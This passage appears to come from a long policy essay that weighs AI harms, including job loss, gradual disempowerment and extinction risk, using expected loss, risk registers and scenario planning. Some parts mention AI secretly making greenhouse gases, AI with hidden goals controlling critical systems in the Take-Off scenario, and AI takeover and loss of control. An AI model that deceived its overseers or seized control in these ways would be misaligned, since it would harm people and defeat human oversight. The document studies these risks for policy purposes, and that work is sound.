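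| AI reduces employment | Partial: fewer young workers in exposed occupations, with the cause in dispute |
| Lower employment shrinks the tax base | Simple arithmetic, unless governments tax AI profits instead |
| Job losses and worse services lead to distrust and unrest | Historical arguments about inequality; AI's own effect is conjectural |
| A weakened state handles an emergency badly | Partial: Covid showed how one emergency can use up a country's capacity |
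| The failure leads to permanent collapse | Conjectural |

The second link depends on politics as well as on AI. Suppose a government raises £60 of every £100 of its revenue from taxes on wages. If total wages fall by 10%, it loses £6. If the lost wages become company profits, which it taxes at half the rate, it gets £3 back. It then has £97 to spend and more unemployed people to support. It could close the gap by taxing profits more heavily, though in Kasirzadeh's scenario corporate resistance prevents this.

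The third link could operate even if AI isn't the cause of the job losses. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that whom the public blames for layoffs matters more than what caused them. People could turn against their government over AI while economists are still debating whether remote work caused the layoffs. But Bales reports that disinformation campaigns had plausibly had little effect on election results by early 2025, so one supposed source of distrust may have been weaker than many feared.

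For the fourth link, Bales cites Covid in Britain, which took up much of the government's attention and at its peaks left hospitals with little spare capacity. A second emergency in those weeks would have been very hard to manage. This is good evidence that crises compete for the same resources, but it doesn't show that distrust or a shrinking tax base makes the response worse. He also mentions the WannaCry cyberattack, which cost the National Health Service £92 million. That is a small sum next to its annual budget of over £100 billion, and the service recovered.

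This chain also conflicts with gradual disempowerment. It requires a state too poor to protect its citizens, while Kulveit and colleagues fear a rich and efficient state that no longer needs its citizens. Bales allows for both. AI could weaken some states and strengthen others, or a weak state could fall to a coup whose leaders then use AI to tighten their control. This is possible, but an assessor should say which danger a particular country faces, because more revenue would help a state that can't afford hospitals but could make things worse in a state that is already too powerful.

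### Could evidence count against these accounts?

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that the accumulative model is too complex to test, and replies that the complexity is realistic. She wants researchers to simulate how harms interact and to monitor early warning signs and critical thresholds. But she leaves the values of those thresholds to later work, and her diagram includes temporary recoveries. Until someone sets the thresholds, the model can fit a bad year as accumulation or a good year as a brief recovery, so neither is much evidence for or against it.

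Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that make their argument easier to test, including labour's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and the proportion of popular content created by people. Labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century, despite the spread of electricity and computers. If AI did a large part of the country's work for a decade and labour's share hardly changed, that would be strong evidence against the economic part of their argument.

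Other good news would be less informative. GDP could grow throughout relative disempowerment, so growth isn't evidence against it. Rising wages wouldn't rule it out either. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages grow while AI automates the first tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. Some of their proposed measures are also weak. For instance, they suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, but laws can become more complicated for many reasons unrelated to AI.

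These measures can test only the early steps. Nobody can confirm that a loss of influence is permanent until it is too late to act. The same is true of a takeover, so this isn't a reason to prefer AGI-centred scenarios.

### Would people fight back?

Jedlička thinks gradual scenarios treat the public as onlookers. He accuses both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group of modelling only feedback that makes the risk worse, and of ignoring resistance and conflict. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier generations.

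He also expects countries to follow different paths. The European Union, with its stronger worker protection and social security, may absorb job losses better than the United States. He thinks the expectation of AGI could cause what he calls a "social singularity", a political upheaval large enough to redirect or stop AI development before AGI arrives.

Whether resistance is enough depends on how strong the feedback is. If each loss of trust in government causes a further loss half as large, the losses add up to twice the first one (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on). If each further loss is 90% as large as the last, they add up to ten times the first. At 100% or more, the total grows without limit. Welfare payments, elections and successful protests can all lower this percentage, so accumulating harms don't have to end in catastrophe. None of the three accounts estimates how strong the feedback would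 be.

Jedlička overstates his case against the two papers. Kasirzadeh expects society's ability to correct itself to diminish, which assumes that it has some now. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice what was happening and stop it. Their best answer is that resistance works because employers and governments depend on people, and AI would remove that dependence. A screenwriters' strike hurts studios because studios need scripts, but a strike achieves very little if AI can do the strikers' work just as well. If this is right, people would have to act while employers and governments still need them.

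Resistance could also make a collapse more likely. Jedlička expects that some of it may be violent, and in Kasirzadeh's scenario riots are a step toward global breakdown. Jedlička accepts that societies' past success in correcting themselves does not guarantee that they will do so again, and gives the example of fossil fuels, whose effect on the climate became clear only after the world had come to depend on them. His argument gives strong reason to doubt a smooth, unopposed decline, but much weaker reason to rule out catastrophe.

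### Could society recover?

Humanity has survived the collapse of past civilisations, but Kasirzadeh argues that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a crisis in one region can quickly become global, as Covid did. This explains how a collapse could spread, but not why it would be permanent. Most economies recovered from Covid, helped by vaccines that travelled along the same trade routes as the virus. Her scenario ends in wars and failing infrastructure, which could kill a great many people, but she doesn't explain why the survivors couldn't rebuild over the following centuries. She also mentions a weaker version, accumulative *catastrophic* risk, which is easier to defend.

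Gradual disempowerment has a better argument for permanence. People who own little, earn nothing and have no soldiers on their side would have no obvious way to win back their influence, and neither would people under the AI-backed rulers in section 5. But these outcomes require the most capable AI, and across the three accounts, the case for permanence gets weaker as the AI gets closer to what exists today. Present harms could plausibly leave society much more vulnerable to a disaster, but arguments that this would lead to an existential catastrophe usually depend on something close to AGI.

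### Does this make every harm existential?

If voice fraud, lost jobs and facial recognition can all count as existential risks, officials can no longer use the label to decide what to do first. People are also tempted to use it just because it attracts attention and money.

Kasirzadeh says that not all social harms have existential implications, and she chose those in her scenario for their potential to damage whole systems. Bales tentatively suggests focusing first on concentrated power and on anything that undermines people's ability to reflect and cooperate. An assessor could test for this by asking whether a harm makes society worse at handling other harms. A fraudster who uses a cloned voice to empty a pensioner's account does her serious harm but leaves the emergency services as capable as before. If such fraud became so common that people hung up on genuine flood warnings, it would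 make society worse at handling floods.

The test identifies harms that could contribute to a larger disaster, but that is only one reason to act on a harm. A biased hiring tool might shut thousands of people out of work for years without making a pandemic harder to fight. Those people would deserve a regulator's help even if nobody could connect their case to human extinction.

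## How can a likely, limited harm be weighed against an uncertain catastrophe?

A government with a limited budget may have to choose between helping people who have lost work to AI and reducing a small chance that millions will die. Risk analysts usually compare such harms by expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. A 50% chance of losing $10 billion has an expected loss of $5 billion, and so does a 1% chance of losing $500 billion.

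Expected loss measures the size of a problem, but an official also needs to know how much of that loss her budget could prevent. Spending the next million dollars on an enormous risk that nobody can reduce would be a poor use of the money. It is better to set priorities by comparing how much expected loss one more unit of effort would avert on each problem.

The Federation of American Scientists treats risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence, so halving any one of these halves the risk. This formula helps show where effort might work. A hospital can't stop criminals from wanting to attack it, but it can make its computers harder to break into, or keep paper records so that an attack does less damage.

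Neither rule adjusts for who is harmed. A $1,000 loss counts the same whether it falls on a laid-off clerk or a wealthy shareholder, so an assessor who thinks the clerk's loss matters more has to give it more weight.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose a group of governments is comparing two risks over the next ten years. One is a labour shock, with a 60% chance of costing $5 trillion in lost income, so its expected loss is $3 trillion. The other is an AI-aided pandemic, with a 0.2% chance of killing 100 million people. If the governments value each life at $2 million, the pandemic would cost $200 trillion, so its expected loss is $400 billion. By this measure, the labour shock is more than seven times as large a risk.

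The governments have an extra $10 billion to spend. Spending it on retraining and income support would reduce the expected loss from the labour shock by 1%, or $30 billion. Spending it on detecting new diseases and testing AI models would cut the probability of the pandemic by a tenth, from 0.2% to 0.18%, and reduce the expected loss by $40 billion. The pandemic should therefore come first, although its expected loss is much smaller. The priority may change as spending grows. If a second $10 billion spent on the pandemic would reduce the expected loss by only $20 billion, that money should go to the labour shock.

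| What changes | Labour shock: loss averted | Pandemic: loss averted | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $30 billion | $40 billion | Pandemic |
| Pandemic ten times as likely (2%) | $30 billion | $400 billion | Pandemic |
| Pandemic a tenth as likely (0.02%) | $30 billion | $4 billion | Labour shock |
| Period of three years (30% and 0.02%) | $15 billion | $4 billion | Labour shock |
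| Period of thirty years (90% and 1%) | $45 billion | $200 billion | Pandemic |

The shorter period lowers both probabilities, but it lowers the pandemic's more, because the example assumes that sufficiently capable AI is still some years away. Over ten years, the two options are equally good if the probability of the pandemic is 0.15%. Ranking them therefore depends on distinguishing a 0.15% chance of such an event from a 0.2% chance, which nobody can do reliably.

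Future generations affect the comparison most if a catastrophe could cause extinction. Suppose the pandemic has a 0.02% chance, and one such pandemic in 100 would kill all 8 billion people alive. Counting only those people, the extra $10 billion would avert about $7 billion in harm, and the labour shock would still come first. If the governments also counted 80 billion people who would otherwise be born later, and valued their lives equally, the same spending would avert about $39 billion in harm, and the pandemic would come first. If they gave each future life a tenth of the value of a present one, the figure would be about $10 billion, and the labour shock would come first. More evidence about AI wouldn't settle how much weight future lives should get.

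### Does a greater danger need less evidence?

The philosopher Huw Price thinks people often demand too much evidence before they take a potential catastrophe seriously. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

Institutions already apply this principle by putting the burden of proof on the side whose mistake would do more harm. Emergency departments treat many people as possible heart attack patients who turn out not to be, because sending a real one home could kill them. Criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free, because convicting an innocent person is worse. Price concludes that even experts need an exceptionally strong case to set aside the risk of extinction from AI. He thinks the editors of *Nature* could not have had one for their 2023 editorial, described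 in section 1.

The loss of the Challenger shuttle is his main example of what can go wrong. The day before the launch, Roger Boisjoly and four other engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals for the booster rockets, warned that the weather was too cold to launch safely. NASA officials objected, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted them to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers, and the seven people aboard died. The engineers had no large statistical trials to support their warning, but a delay would have done very little harm by comparison.

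Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, roughly one per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. The comparison is awkward because airlines run that risk about 100,000 times a day, and it isn't clear what part of AI development corresponds to one flight. But his argument depends only on the claim that the acceptable probability should be far lower for extinction than for ordinary accidents.

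Price's argument is strongest as a reason to investigate. A doctor who suspects a heart attack will order a cheap test on weak evidence, but she'll want to know more before she operates, because surgery can also kill. Similarly, a small chance of catastrophe can easily justify research and monitoring. A ban on training new models is harder to justify, because it might delay useful medicines or leave the field to less careful developers.

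### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, think governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that none of the three ways a forecaster can justify a probability works for this risk.

- **Past cases.** An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from thousands of similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough.
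- **Theory.** Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and politics.
- **Judgement.** A forecaster can point to her record, but success in predicting elections is poor evidence of skill at predicting extinction.

A forecaster with a good record may also exaggerate rare risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters. One always gives the true probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be confident of showing that the first was better. A forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million could therefore look excellent.

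The estimates also vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters said very close to zero. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. A tenfold change was enough to reverse the ranking in the worked example, and these forecasters' estimates differed by a factor of at least 100.

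Some people who favor using probabilities share part of this concern. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* describes quantifying uncertainty as generally a good idea, but treats the probability that a bridge will collapse as structurally different from a personal estimate of the probability of doom.

Price replies to the objection that no objective probabilities exist for AI. He thinks AI differs from the Challenger only in degree, since risk managers often have to work with imprecise and disputed estimates. Doing nothing is also a choice, and it implies a judgement about the risk. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asks how, if nobody can estimate existential risk, they can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase that risk.

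An assessor can also use expected loss without trusting anyone's estimate of the catastrophe's probability, by calculating the probability at which the decision would change. If that threshold were one in a billion, or 90%, people who disagreed widely about AI could still agree on what to do. In the worked example it was 0.15%, which is well inside the disputed range, so the calculation can't settle the decision.

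Part of the dispute is about what needs to be justified. Price puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss the risk, while Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who want to restrict AI, because they think a democratic state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone could consistently accept both by funding research into a catastrophe on weak evidence but requiring stronger evidence before prohibiting anything. The hard case is a danger for which strong evidence would come too late, as in the evidence dilemma of section 1.

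Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. This is a sensible starting point, but as a strict rule it would exclude most insurance. Fire insurance would be a waste of money for a homeowner whose house had no real chance of burning down, but people buy it because they can't be sure that theirs won't. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that policymakers also ask, "What would we do if we are wrong?" This question applies both to people who expect no catastrophe and to those who fear one.

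### Extinction as the wrong test

Writers in the Breakthrough Journal object both to the numbers and to the choice of extinction as the outcome to weigh. They think the AI safety debate has focused on far-fetched routes to extinction and neglected more plausible catastrophes. They say they have no special expertise in AI but have spent years examining environmental predictions of doom.

The Breakthrough Journal gives the example of a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that looked for ways AI could cause extinction. By the journal's account, RAND ruled out nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone, though a war could kill hundreds of millions or even billions. RAND considered extinction through global heating plausible because AI might secretly manufacture very potent greenhouse gases. The journal asks why an AI that could secretly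 take over so much industry couldn't also make more warheads.

Their criticism is convincing if only people alive today count. A war that killed 2 billion people would be a quarter as bad as the extinction of 8 billion, so if it were ten times as likely, its expected loss would be two and a half times as large. But if the 80 billion future people in the worked example count equally, extinction would be 44 times as bad as the war, and its expected loss would be larger even if it were a tenth as likely. People who reject extinction as the test are often also rejecting the view that future people count equally, even if they don't say so.

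### Tiny chances of vast harm

Expected loss can give absurd results when the harm is large enough. Suppose someone claims that a $10 billion programme would reduce the chance of extinction by one in a trillion, and that extinction would prevent a billion billion future lives. The programme would save a million lives on average, worth $2 trillion at $2 million each, and would rank above every option in the table. If a government still preferred to help the unemployed, the programme's supporters could make its expected benefit a thousand times larger by assuming a thousand times as many future lives.

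Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging". Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternity in hell is reason enough to believe in God. They warn that the same reasoning would make existential risk everyone's top priority all the time.

Price accepts that this is a reasonable worry in general, but replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Even 0.38% is well within the range of risks people insure against. However, his reply depends on estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor don't trust. It also addresses the size of the risk, while a government needs to know how much its own spending would change that risk. Even if extinction had a 3% chance, a particular research grant might reduce that chance by only one in a billion. The worked example had a mild version of this problem. When the governments counted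 future generations equally, a reduction of two in ten million in the chance of extinction was enough to put the pandemic first.

One possible solution is to ignore all probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a million. But 10,000 separate risks of one in a million add up to about 1%, and the threshold would exclude them all.

A better solution is to ask for evidence that a policy would reduce the risk at all. If an official can't tell whether a research programme would make extinction slightly less or slightly more likely, she has no reason to multiply the claimed benefit by trillions of lives. This doesn't remove the problem completely, since there may be weak evidence in favour of the programme, but it does require supporters to explain how the programme would work instead of just citing a larger number of lives at stake.

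### Separating chance from ignorance

An expert who estimates a 25% chance of catastrophe may have studied the question thoroughly or may know almost nothing about it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes two additional measures to show the difference.

Lohn illustrates Belief and Plausibility with a six-sided die. Suppose you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. You know of one star, so the evidence supports a star on 1/6 of rolls, which Lohn calls Belief. Only two sides are definitely blank, so up to 4/6 of rolls could produce a star, which he calls Plausibility. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, you might put the probability at 1/3. If you had seen all six sides, all three numbers would be the same.

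An expert assessing a possible catastrophe would assign three weights that add up to 1: her certainty that it will happen (C), her certainty that it won't (N) and her ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is 1 − N, and the implied probability is C ÷ (C + N). An expert with C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and no ignorance gives a probability of 25%. So does one with C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996. An official might reasonably buy protection on the first expert's advice and fund more research on the second's.

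The method could also help locate disagreements. In one study, people concerned about AI put the chance of extinction at 25%, and sceptics put it at 0.1%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief, 0.0005, if the sceptics thought they had much stronger evidence against extinction. They would then disagree mainly about the reasons to expect safety.

Lohn acknowledges that experts would still have to guess the inputs, and the ways of combining their answers can conflict. Suppose two experts claim no ignorance and put the chance of a catastrophe at 15% and 20%. One standard rule gives a combined Plausibility of about 4%, because both experts offer strong evidence against a catastrophe. Another treats their disagreement as ignorance and gives 32%. The method also tends to favour poorly understood risks. Almost anything is plausible if nobody has evidence against it, so an official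 who ranked risks by Plausibility alone could put an obscure danger above a well-studied one that kills people every year.

### The reasonable worst case

National risk registers compare very different emergencies, from floods to terrorist attacks. Each emergency could unfold in many ways, so assessors first have to choose which version to rate. According to a government document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), British officials ask for a "reasonable worst case scenario" for every risk, and this scenario must be challenging but plausible. This prevents them from comparing the best case of one risk with the worst case of another.

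The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of its National Security Risk Assessment, and *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), also from the Government, explains the ratings. Assessors put the likelihood of each scenario into one of five bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%. They consider malicious acts over two years, because such threats change quickly, and other risks over five. They rate impact from 1 to 5, based on the most severe consequences for areas such as human welfare, essential services and the economy. A future pandemic, for example, has an impact rating of 5 and a likelihood of 5–25%.

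These bands spare officials from inventing a precise probability, but they hide differences that matter for catastrophes. In the worked example, the difference between a 0.2% and a 0.02% chance of a pandemic over ten years reversed the ranking, yet both would fall into the lowest band. The impact scale has a similar limit, since a national power cut scores 5 and human extinction could score no higher. Assessors also exclude "highly unlikely extremes", which might account for most of the expected loss from AI.

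These choices are reasonable for a document that helps hospitals, businesses and local authorities plan for emergencies, since none of them could plan for extinction. They are less suitable for deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction.

The register also separates sudden events from slow ones. The UK Government classes AI as a chronic risk, meaning one that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. Its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 such risks and uses a different method from the register. Assessors of sudden events have to consider how AI could make those events worse, so they still cover AI-assisted cyberattacks. But gradual job losses and a pandemic would appear in different documents, and nobody would have to rank one against the other.

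A sudden loss of control over AI doesn't fit the chronic category well. In the parliamentary answer *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), the minister Dan Jarvis said that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has a separate register that includes loss-of-control scenarios.

### Tracing how an AI system could do harm

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to study accidents that have rarely or never happened. They work out which sequences of failures could damage a reactor's core and estimate how likely each sequence is. This shows them where an extra safeguard would help most.

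The traditional method suits machines whose parts have known failure rates. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers, but nobody can divide a language model this way, and the model may find ways to fail that its developers never considered. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, therefore change the method. Their assessors take these steps:

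1. They look for hazards by going through the system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it can access and which parts of society it could affect. This makes them less likely to check only the best-known dangers.
2. They trace how each hazard could lead to harm, including harm that spreads from one part of society to another.
3. They break complicated scenarios into smaller parts and estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten. They also write down their evidence and assumptions.
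4. They compare these estimates with the results of tests and other assessments, and combine them in a report card.

For example, assessors worried that a system could get into confidential files would first work out possible routes of attack and then test whether the system could use them.

The main advantage is that other people can check the reasoning. Someone who thinks the risk is exaggerated can dispute a particular step, which is impossible when an expert only says "10%". The bands can become very wide, though. If a harm requires three steps, each with a probability between 1% and 10%, its overall probability is between one in a million and one in a thousand. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly object that the method replaces one guess with several.

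The method starts from a particular AI system, so it works best for harms that assessors can trace to that system. Wisakanto and colleagues also want it to cover indirect effects on society, but this will be much harder for effects such as the fall in junior hiring. Thousands of firms use many different models, and each model may raise the risk only slightly.

### Planning for five futures

All these methods require someone to have thought of the harm first. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that for frontier AI nobody can list all the relevant events, let alone give them probabilities. It recommends that analysts systematically imagine plausible catastrophes before estimating losses and probabilities.

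The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures for British officials to test their policies against. It covers both good and bad outcomes, and deliberately leaves out how likely each future is. The futures differ on six uncertainties: AI's capability, who has access to it, security, adoption, job losses and global cooperation.

The office developed its method in 2023 with over 70 experts. They chose two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations (2<sup>5</sup>). They removed those that made little sense, which left 13, and voted for the five that seemed most varied and informative. For the 2026 edition, the office made job losses a sixth uncertainty and rewrote the scenarios. It groups them into three trajectories, in which AI progress slows, continues or takes off.

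| Scenario | AI progress by 2030 | Jobs | Some of the dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows; AI beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Losses mainly in junior and routine work | Fake media damage trust, but defences contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Slows, as in Slow Burn | Considerable losses | Criminals and others misuse widely available models |
| Augmented Growth | Continues; AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Some losses, many new jobs | Countries may secretly break safety standards |
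| Transformation Economy | Continues, as in Augmented Growth | Large losses in office and professional work | Most profits go abroad, and Britain depends more on the United States |
| Take-Off | Accelerates; AI beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Widespread losses | AI systems with hidden goals control critical systems |

AGI, as defined in section 1, exists in the last three scenarios, but only Take-Off resembles the takeover stories in section 6. In Transformation Economy, AI systems are generally safe, and the main problems are lost jobs and dependence on foreign companies. An official who used these scenarios would find it hard to treat economic harm and AGI as separate subjects.

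Suppose she wants to test a retraining scheme. It might work in Slow Burn, where displaced workers move to other careers, often for much lower pay. In Transformation Economy, far more people would need help, and there might be few office jobs to retrain them for. She can see this weakness without knowing which future is more likely, and she could address it by adding income support that begins if job losses pass a certain level.

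Scenarios can also mislead. The Government Office for Science generally assumes that more capable AI will lead to wider use, though it acknowledges that laws, culture and limited access could prevent this. It also says officials may need to do more work on effects such as loneliness and job quality. Its scenarios end in 2030, with only a brief outlook to 2040, so they give little space to harms that take decades to develop.

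Without stated likelihoods, readers may also assume that each of the five futures has a one in five chance, which the office never claims. They may prefer a policy that works in four scenarios to one that works in three, even if the first policy fails disastrously in Take-Off. To decide how much to spend on protection against Take-Off, officials still need at least a rough idea of how likely it is.

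## Does attention to AGI take attention away from present harms?

The official in section 8 already knew about both risks when she compared them. Critics of AGI-centred scenarios, such as the editors of *Nature* in 2023, think that talk of extinction keeps present harms from reaching officials like her. This causal claim could be true in some areas and false in others. Voters might go on worrying about deepfakes while legislators lose interest in them, or legislators might stay interested while researchers leave for better-funded work on superintelligence. Claims about the effects on public concern, policy, and research money and talent therefore need separate evidence.

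For public concern, policy and research, the question is whether present harms would get more attention if people talked less about AGI. An experiment can test this for public concern by showing frightening headlines to some people and not to others. No experiment can show how the last three years of lawmaking would have gone without the extinction statement, so the evidence on policy and research is weaker.

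### The critics' case

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a 2025 position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp make one of the fullest cases against giving AGI so much prominence. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but object that AGI gets "outsized attention" when the models people already use urgently need governing.

Some critics think that many leading figures in AI treat AGI as inevitable. In their view, people then debate how to make a coming superintelligence share human values, and stop asking which AI systems they want, who should build them and under what limits.

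They also object to the expected-loss calculations in section 8, because counting future generations lets extinction outweigh any violation of a living person's rights. They write that near-term and long-term work could in theory inform each other, but not while one side uses a method that always ranks the other's concerns second. They suspect that such methods also favour dangers with short causal chains, which are easier to model. In their example of a longer one, human rights violations erode democracy, and the weakened democracies then fail to cooperate against an existential threat. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI. They accept that the suspected bias needs empirical research.

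The criticism of the method is fair when aimed at someone who counts all future people equally and acts on the result. It applies much less to a government that caps its impact scores, as Britain does in its risk register.

Critics' most pointed charge is that talk about AGI benefits large AI companies. They argue that warning about superintelligence makes a company look responsible and costs it nothing. Either AI stays under control and the profits continue, or it doesn't and profits no longer matter. Rules on energy use, working conditions or emotional manipulation, however, would cost the company money now.

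This argument is convincing about talk of AGI but less so about regulation. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because he feared it would burden the state's AI companies. Rules meant to prevent a distant catastrophe can evidently be expensive for companies now. A company could still gain from discussing AGI while opposing laws about it, so this narrower version of the charge remains plausible. Even if companies benefit from warning about AGI, their warnings may be true.

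Müller and Spielkamp also describe how money buys access to legislators. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism (a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good), funded a fellowship that placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the US Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that people worried about existential risk had a route to a powerful legislator. Evidence that they distracted him from present harms would have to come from what Congress and the government then wrote.

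### Do frightening headlines change what people worry about?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as an existential threat. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would differ only in what they read about.

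Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely they were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average ratings.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Statistically significant after adjustment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
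| The same | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| The same | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | Just short of it |
| The same | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| The same | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm, but there is no consistent sign that they made people less worried about immediate harm. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

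The fall of 0.42 is the only result that supports the critics. It narrowly missed the usual standard for significance after adjustment for the number of hypotheses, which matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 in advance and a few would probably look true by chance. There was no fall in the third experiment, which deserves more weight because it had more participants and each of them rated every statement instead of one chosen at random.

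This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, in which hearing about extinction makes people care less about bias or lost jobs. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in concluding from it that the claim "simply is not true". Participants answered soon after reading five headlines, whereas the critics fear the effect of years of coverage. Participants could also rate both kinds of harm 9 out of 10, but governments have to divide limited money and parliamentary time, so short-run survey answers are weak evidence about budgets or laws. Hoes herself made a weaker claim than the title does, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

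### What American documents cover

The MIT AI Risk Initiative has used a language model to rate about 1,000 laws, bills, standards and other governance documents, most of them from the United States, by the risks they cover. The documents most often cover security flaws in AI systems, failures of governance, unreliable performance, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The least covered risks include the welfare of AI systems, harm from interacting agents, the devaluation of human work, concentrated power and environmental damage.

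*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives counts for the 684 federal documents in the collection whose last major activity was between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. "In detail" means a document sets out specific measures, usually in a paragraph or more.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in detail |
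|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against people's | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Concentrated power | 21 | 1 |
| Interacting agents | 9 | 1 |

AGI-centred scenarios do not seem to have taken over American policy. Only 38 federal documents (under 6%) mention AI systems with goals of their own, and nearly five times as many mention privacy. The critics are right that federal documents neglect jobs, the environment and concentrated power, but AI takeover can hardly have displaced these topics, since the documents neglect it too. Concentrated power and takeover both get little coverage compared with the experts' concern about them in section 3.

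More documents mention dangerous capabilities than discrimination, but much of the dangerous capabilities category is about misuse, which doesn't require AGI.

The counts describe only one collection, though in detail. They combine six years into one total, so they can't show whether coverage of discrimination fell after the spring of 2023, as the distraction claim predicts. A minor bill counts as much as a major executive order, and proposals count as much as laws. The collection also leaves out general laws that don't mention AI, such as most employment and competition law, so jobs and concentrated power may be better covered than they appear.

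The ratings are approximate. The researchers chose the language model after comparing several with human reviewers on only six documents, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative says a systematic validation is still under way. It has also found that the model tends to rate documents as covering a risk when they only use governance language. An older version of its *AI Governance Map* warns that the model misinterprets "governance failure", so the table omits that category. The table also omits fraud and weapons because the appendix by Hung and colleagues swaps their descriptions.

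None of this is likely to raise the count from 38 mentions to several hundred, so the mapping is decent evidence that fear of a takeover doesn't dominate federal documents. But it is very weak evidence of what those documents would have said if nobody had voiced that fear.

### The British institute drops bias

In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and stressed that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (Fortune, 2025). This is the kind of event the critics warn about, because a public body with money and staff explicitly set aside a present harm.

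But the government's reasons for renaming the institute don't fit the distraction claim well. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, wrote that the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. Criminals already use AI for fraud and abuse, and the institute gained a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office. In his speech at the Munich Security Conference, Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and talked about growth. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee had also called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, though the committee did not rule out catastrophe.

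Crime and national security therefore seem to have displaced bias more than AGI did. The institute also continued AGI-related work. Its first grant fund under the new name offered up to £200,000 per project for protecting critical industries, preventing misuse, and keeping highly capable systems under human oversight and control, according to the UK government.

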